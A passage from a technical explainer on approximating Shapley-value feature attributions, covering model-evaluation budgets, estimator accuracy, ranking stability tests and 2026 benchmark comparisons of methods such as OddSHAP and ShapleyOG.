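Faith-SHAP is the better choice for predicting the model's output on other coalitions with a polynomial of limited order. Its coefficients describe that polynomial, so the interaction between A and B can change when the user raises the order k. In the loan game, that interaction rises from 4.5 at order two to 6 at order three. The SII measures a pair's average interaction effect, which for A and B stays at 4.5 at every order. Raising the order changes only the points that the approximation assigns to smaller groups.

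Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues prove that the staged approximation is correct at every order, and that a weighted regression returns the SII for pairs. For groups of three or more, they conjecture the corresponding regression based on numerical checks. They offer two versions of the algorithm, only one of which is consistent. In their experiments on several datasets and types of model, KernelSHAP-IQ was more accurate than earlier methods, which estimate the SII by sampling and averaging.

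The number of interactions limits all of these methods. With 20 features there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. By default, the SHAP library uses 2,088 evaluations for 20 features, which is about ten per coefficient if the function includes all pairs, but only 1.5 if it also includes all triples.

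## How many model evaluations does an accurate explanation need?

In most tests, ten coalition evaluations per feature give rough attributions for a prediction, and a hundred per feature give fairly accurate ones. Ranking two features with nearly equal attributions can take many thousands. The number depends on how strongly the features interact and on what the explanation has to show, so a short trial run is a better guide than any general rule.

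### Counting the model calls

The total number of model calls is

coalitions × background rows × predictions explained

For 20 features, the SHAP library's default of 2,088 coalitions and 100 background rows requires 208,800 model evaluations per prediction. Explaining 1,000 predictions takes about 209 million evaluations, or 58 hours at 1,000 evaluations a second.

Some papers on estimators count marginal contributions instead of coalition evaluations, although each contribution can take two evaluations. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* argues for counting every evaluation of v.

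Evaluating m coalitions on N background rows takes m·N model calls. The squared error is roughly a/m + b/N, where a and b depend on the model. For a fixed number of calls, this error is smallest when the two terms are equal. Suppose 2,088 coalitions and 100 rows leave standard errors of 0.002 from the coalitions and 0.010 from the rows, or 0.0102 combined. Using 418 coalitions and 500 rows takes about as many calls and lowers the combined error to 0.0063. Halving that error takes four times as many coalitions and four times as many rows, and so 16 times as many calls.

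Covert and Lee avoid part of this multiplication in global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. They draw one random data point with each coalition instead of averaging every coalition over the dataset. In tests on two datasets, only the estimators that combined this with complementary pairs converged on both. The same idea should work for explaining a single prediction, by drawing one random background row with each coalition. Halving the error would then take four times as many model evaluations.

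### What counts as accurate

Suppose three features have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.02. The estimate (0.29, 0.30, 0.02) has a relative squared error of 0.001 but ranks the wrong feature first. The estimate (0.40, 0.29, −0.08) has 100 times the squared error but ranks the features correctly. A bank that tells rejected applicants the main reasons for its decision needs the correct top features, while someone who adds up attributions over groups of features needs small errors.

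Most benchmarks report squared error, which requires the exact Shapley values. Users don't have these, so they often run the program again to see whether the answer changes. If it does, at least one answer is inaccurate, but runs that agree may still share the same error.

### How much rankings change between runs

Estimates from a thousand coalitions can rank features quite differently from one run to the next. Goldwasser and Hooker tested control variates on a neural network trained on the German credit data and added up how many places the features moved in the ranking between two runs. The total averaged about 60, or three places for each of the 20 features, and control variates reduced it to about 20. Noise in the coalition values caused some of this movement.

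Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether a ranking could be due to chance. Their procedure compares the top feature with all the others, then the second feature with those below it, and so on, until a difference is not statistically significant. If the next-ranked feature is the hardest to distinguish from the one being tested and the permitted error rate is 5%, their estimates must differ by more than 1.96 times the standard error of the difference.

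On the German credit data, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at that error rate. At an error rate of 20%, the median number of confirmed ranks was still only two. An unconfirmed ranking may well be correct, but the sample was too small to show it.

The test treats the features' errors as independent, which is not quite true of KernelSHAP. Even so, when Goldwasser and Hooker ran it on 30 inputs from each of five datasets, the share of runs with a false confirmation did not exceed the chosen rate for any input.

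### How many samples separate two features

The same paper gives a sample size for telling feature i from feature j:

n = ( 1.96 / (φ_i − φ_j) )² · ( σ_i² + σ_j² )

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of a single sampled marginal contribution of feature i. The formula is for Shapley sampling, which draws n separate samples for each feature. If both standard deviations are 0.1, separating attributions that differ by 0.02 takes about 190 samples per feature, and separating attributions that differ by 0.002 takes about 19,000. For KernelSHAP, the formula needs the variance of the difference between the two estimates.

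Sampling until a gap becomes significant confirms too many false rankings, because every extra test is another chance to be wrong. One remedy is a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence and stays valid however often the program checks. Another is to discard the two features' samples after each failed test and draw new ones, using the formula to choose how many. This works well for Shapley sampling. On one census prediction, for example, marital status ranked first by such a wide margin that the program needed only its initial 100 samples for that feature.

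Discarding samples is impractical for KernelSHAP because all the features share the same coalitions. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore used the sequential test. It could confirm which five features were the most important, but in nine of ten settings it could not confirm their order within budgets similar to the SHAP library's defaults.

### Stable explanations can still be wrong

*Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) makes KernelSHAP stable by removing its randomness. The researchers first ran the SHAP library 20 times on one input from a 16-feature dataset of dry beans, using 200 coalitions per run, and kept the top four features each time. They report a Jaccard coefficient of 0.74, which they define as the number of features common to all 20 explanations divided by the number that appear in any of them.

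That definition can't produce 0.74 here. The coefficient is 1 if all the sets of four are identical. If any set differs, at most three features are common to all the sets and at least five appear in at least one, so the coefficient is at most 0.6. The 0.74 is probably an average over pairs of runs, in which case up to 65% of the pairs disagreed about the top four.

The ST-SHAP method evaluates all coalitions of sizes 1 and d − 1, then all of sizes 2 and d − 2, and so on, where d is the number of features. It samples at random only from sizes that the budget can't cover in full. With 15 features, budgets of 30, 240 or 1,150 coalitions exactly cover the first one, two or three pairs of sizes, so there is no random sampling and every run gives the same result.

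The cheapest version uses only the 2d coalitions that have one feature present or one feature missing. It averages what a feature adds to the empty coalition and what it adds when all the others are present. It then adjusts all the features equally to get the right total. These coalitions form complementary pairs, so the result is exact if no interaction involves more than two features. Kelodjou and colleagues compared it with the exact values for three kinds of model. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than giving every feature the same value:

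| Dataset | Features | Support vector machine | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 13 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Movie | 19 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Adult | 12 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Dry Bean | 16 | −0.07 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Credit Card | 23 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

These are means over the explained inputs. Kelodjou and colleagues conclude that the scores stay very close to the exact values, which is true of about half the cases. In the two worst cases, perfectly stable scores were on average about as accurate as an equal split. The medians in those two cases were higher, at 0.51 for the support vector machine and 0.21 for the random forest, so a few very poor explanations pulled the means down.

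### A stopping rule and a forecast

Covert and Lee judge precision against the spread of the attributions. Their program stops when

largest standard error < t · (largest attribution − smallest attribution)

with a tolerance t of, for example, 0.01. Standard errors shrink in proportion to 1/√m, so the program can also forecast how many samples it will need:

N = (1/t²) · ( σ_max / range )²

Here σ_max is the largest standard error so far multiplied by the square root of the number of samples, and the range is the largest attribution minus the smallest. If σ_max is half the range, a tolerance of 1% requires 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500 samples. A tolerance of 2% requires 625, and 0.5% requires 10,000. When the program draws complementary pairs, N counts pairs, so the number of evaluations is twice as large.

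In the loan game, each KernelSHAP draw has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points and the range is 11 points, so KernelSHAP should need about 413 draws to reduce the standard error to 1% of the range. The unbiased version would need about 24,000. But the game has only eight coalitions, so a program should always check first whether it can evaluate every coalition.

Covert and Lee tested the forecast on a SHAP explanation for the census data and on two methods for global explanations, repeating each test at least 100 times. Early forecasts were too high on average, but both the bias and the spread shrank as samples accumulated. For KernelSHAP, one likely cause of the high forecasts is that regression is unstable on the small batches used to estimate the variance. A high forecast may waste time, but it doesn't make the explanation less accurate.

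Estimates that meet the tolerance can still rank features in the wrong order. If two features each have a standard error of 1% of the range and their errors are independent, a 95% test can separate them only when their estimates differ by about 2.8% of the range. Small attributions can also have large relative errors. If one attribution is 10 and the rest lie between 0 and 0.1, a tolerance of 1% allows a standard error of about 0.1, which is as large as the small attributions.

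### Which estimator gives the most for 100 evaluations per feature?

Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 methods on eight games for their 2026 paper on OddSHAP, with 74 to 115 evaluations per feature and 30 predictions per game. DistilBERT and ViT16 are neural networks for text and images, and the other models are tree ensembles. The table gives the mean squared errors of four methods:

| Game | Features | Evaluations | Random orders | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
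|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 1,440 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Estate | 15 | 1,722 | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ViT16 | 16 | 1,705 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| IL60 | 60 | 5,521 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
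| CG60 | 60 | 5,521 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| NHANES | 79 | 5,864 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Average rank | | | 5.62 | 3.25 | 2.62 | 1.50 |

Errors are comparable only within a row, because the outputs have different units. Permutation sampling, which adds features in random orders, had 3 to 16 times the error of Leverage SHAP. Both errors fall roughly in proportion to 1/m, so permutation sampling would need about 3 to 16 times as many evaluations to match Leverage SHAP's error. On the five games with 30 or more features, OddSHAP's error was 4 to 16 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's.

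On the two neural networks, the gains were smaller and RegressionMSR did slightly better than OddSHAP. For DistilBERT, the typical error of an attribution was about 0.009 with Leverage SHAP and 0.007 with OddSHAP, a difference few users would notice.

OddSHAP ranked first on the four largest games and second on the other four. On the cancer data, it had nearly seven times the error of FFD-RD, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025. FFD-RD evaluates a fixed set of coalitions whose number grows with d², and it assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. That assumption suits tree ensembles much better than neural networks. On DistilBERT, FFD-RD had 35 times the error of OddSHAP.

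Several of the leading methods share authors. Witter co-wrote Leverage SHAP, RegressionMSR, PolySHAP and OddSHAP. Fumagalli worked on the last two, and Butler on ProxySPEX and OddSHAP. These researchers had little reason to run their own earlier methods badly, but they chose the games and the settings. The benchmark also uses Leverage SHAP in place of the original KernelSHAP. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, who did not develop Leverage SHAP, also found leverage sampling more accurate than kernel sampling on tree ensembles. OddSHAP's larger lead would be more convincing if a group with no method of its own in the comparison reproduced it.

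### Using earlier results to choose the next coalition

The sampling rules described so far ignore the values already observed and treat all features alike. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, November 2026) uses earlier results to choose new coalitions. It is a faster successor to their method ShaplEIG.

Both methods use a Gaussian process, a surrogate that predicts the value of every unevaluated coalition and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It assigns each feature j a number β_j between 0 and 1. Before any evaluations, the correlation between the values of two coalitions is the product of the β_j for all features that are in one coalition but not the other. If two coalitions differ only in a feature with β = 0.99, their values are probably almost the same, so evaluating the second adds little information. It adds much more if they differ only in a feature with β =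 0.5. The program learns the β_j from the evaluation results.

Shapley values are weighted sums of coalition values, so the Gaussian process also provides an estimate and a standard error for each of them. The program scores candidate coalitions by how much evaluating them should reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. This expected information gain is

−½ · log(1 − ρ²)

where ρ² is the share of the remaining variance in v(S) that knowing the Shapley values would explain. The program evaluates the coalition with the highest score and repeats the process.

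ShaplEIG normally relearns the β_j after every evaluation, and a run of 2,048 evaluations took up to 23 hours. ShapleyOG relearns them only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. It also evaluates complementary pairs and models only the odd part of v, which halves the number of data points. In tests on 15 games, ShapleyOG was 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, and its squared error was 3% higher on average.

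Rundel and colleagues compared ShapleyOG with six non-adaptive methods on games with 13 to 111 features. ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and sometimes matched OddSHAP's accuracy with about half as many evaluations. It ranked first at every budget on all five games with more than 60 features, but other methods did better on some games with 20 or fewer. Witter and Fumagalli also co-wrote this paper, so it is not an independent test of OddSHAP.

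Choosing the coalitions takes under a minute for up to 1,024 evaluations, about a minute for 2,048, and around a quarter of an hour for 8,192 on the larger games. Whether this pays depends on how long each coalition evaluation takes:

- At 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner.
- From 0.1 seconds, ShapleyOG has the lower average error for the same total time.

A model that handles 1,000 calls a second takes 0.1 seconds to evaluate a coalition with 100 background rows and 0.001 seconds with a single baseline.

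### Budgets in two 2026 applications

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions. The features are the adjectives, and v(S) is 1 if the model answers correctly with the adjectives in S and 0 otherwise. The study evaluated 200 coalitions for each of 285 questions, which is only two evaluations per feature for each question but still took 57,000 calls for each of five models.

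As a rough estimate of the noise, suppose that the adjectives change whether the answer is correct in a random 10% of coalitions, which gives v(S) a noise variance of 0.09. With 100 features, each KernelSHAP attribution would then have a variance of about 10.3 × 0.09/200, but fitting 99 free coefficients to only 200 values roughly doubles it. The resulting standard error is about 0.1 for one question and 0.006 for the average over all 285 questions.

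With the original prompt, the five most influential adjectives for GPT-4o mini had mean effects between −0.008 and 0.008. If these averages cover all 285 questions, noise of this size could explain most of them, especially since picking the top five out of 100 favours large chance values. The study's data are enough to check this without further model calls, because the standard error of an adjective's average is the standard deviation of its 285 estimates divided by √285. When Malmqvist repeated the analysis with other prompt templates, several effects changed direction. The wording could have caused this, but noise would produce the same pattern.

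Sampling may be unnecessary when there are few inputs. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, explain why a bank's forecast of credit losses changed between two runs. Each coalition is a run that takes some inputs from the new forecast and the rest from the old one. Both complete runs already exist, so exact Shapley values for k inputs require 2^k − 2 more runs. If the inputs are grouped into five blocks, such as the loan portfolio and the economic scenario, that is 30 more runs.

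Fifteen inputs have 32,768 coalitions. If the inputs form five groups of three, and the calculation uses only orders that add all of one group before starting the next, it needs at most 512 coalitions. The resulting attributions, called Owen values, still add up to the total change, but they generally differ from the Shapley values. Mei and Lin therefore recommend this method only when the groups reflect real relationships among the inputs.

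### Choosing a budget

The following procedure uses the trial run to decide how much more computation is worthwhile:

1. Fix the value function and the background rows, then time one complete coalition evaluation.
2. Work out how long all 2^d coalitions would take. If that is acceptable, evaluate them all. Otherwise, consider merging features that belong together, such as the pixels of an image patch.
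3. Decide how precise the attributions must be, or how small a difference between features matters.
4. Run a trial with about 20 evaluations per feature, in complementary pairs and without the lasso. Calculate the standard errors, treating each pair as one observation.
5. To forecast the total number of pairs, divide the current standard error by the target, square the result and multiply by the number of pairs in the trial.
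6. If the forecast is too expensive, try a richer surrogate such as OddSHAP or corrected trees. If each coalition takes 0.1 seconds or more, try ShapleyOG.
7. After the full run, calculate the standard errors again, and repeat the explanation with different coalitions and background rows.

Suppose a model has 20 features and each coalition takes 0.1 seconds to evaluate. Computing exact values would take 29 hours. A trial of 200 pairs of coalitions takes 40 seconds, and the largest standard error is 3% of the range. Reducing that error to 1% takes nine times as many pairs, or 3,600 evaluations and six minutes. If the top two attributions differ by 2% of the range, confirming their order takes about 12 minutes. If they differ by only 0.2%, it takes about 20 hours, and for most purposes it makes more sense to report the two features as tied.
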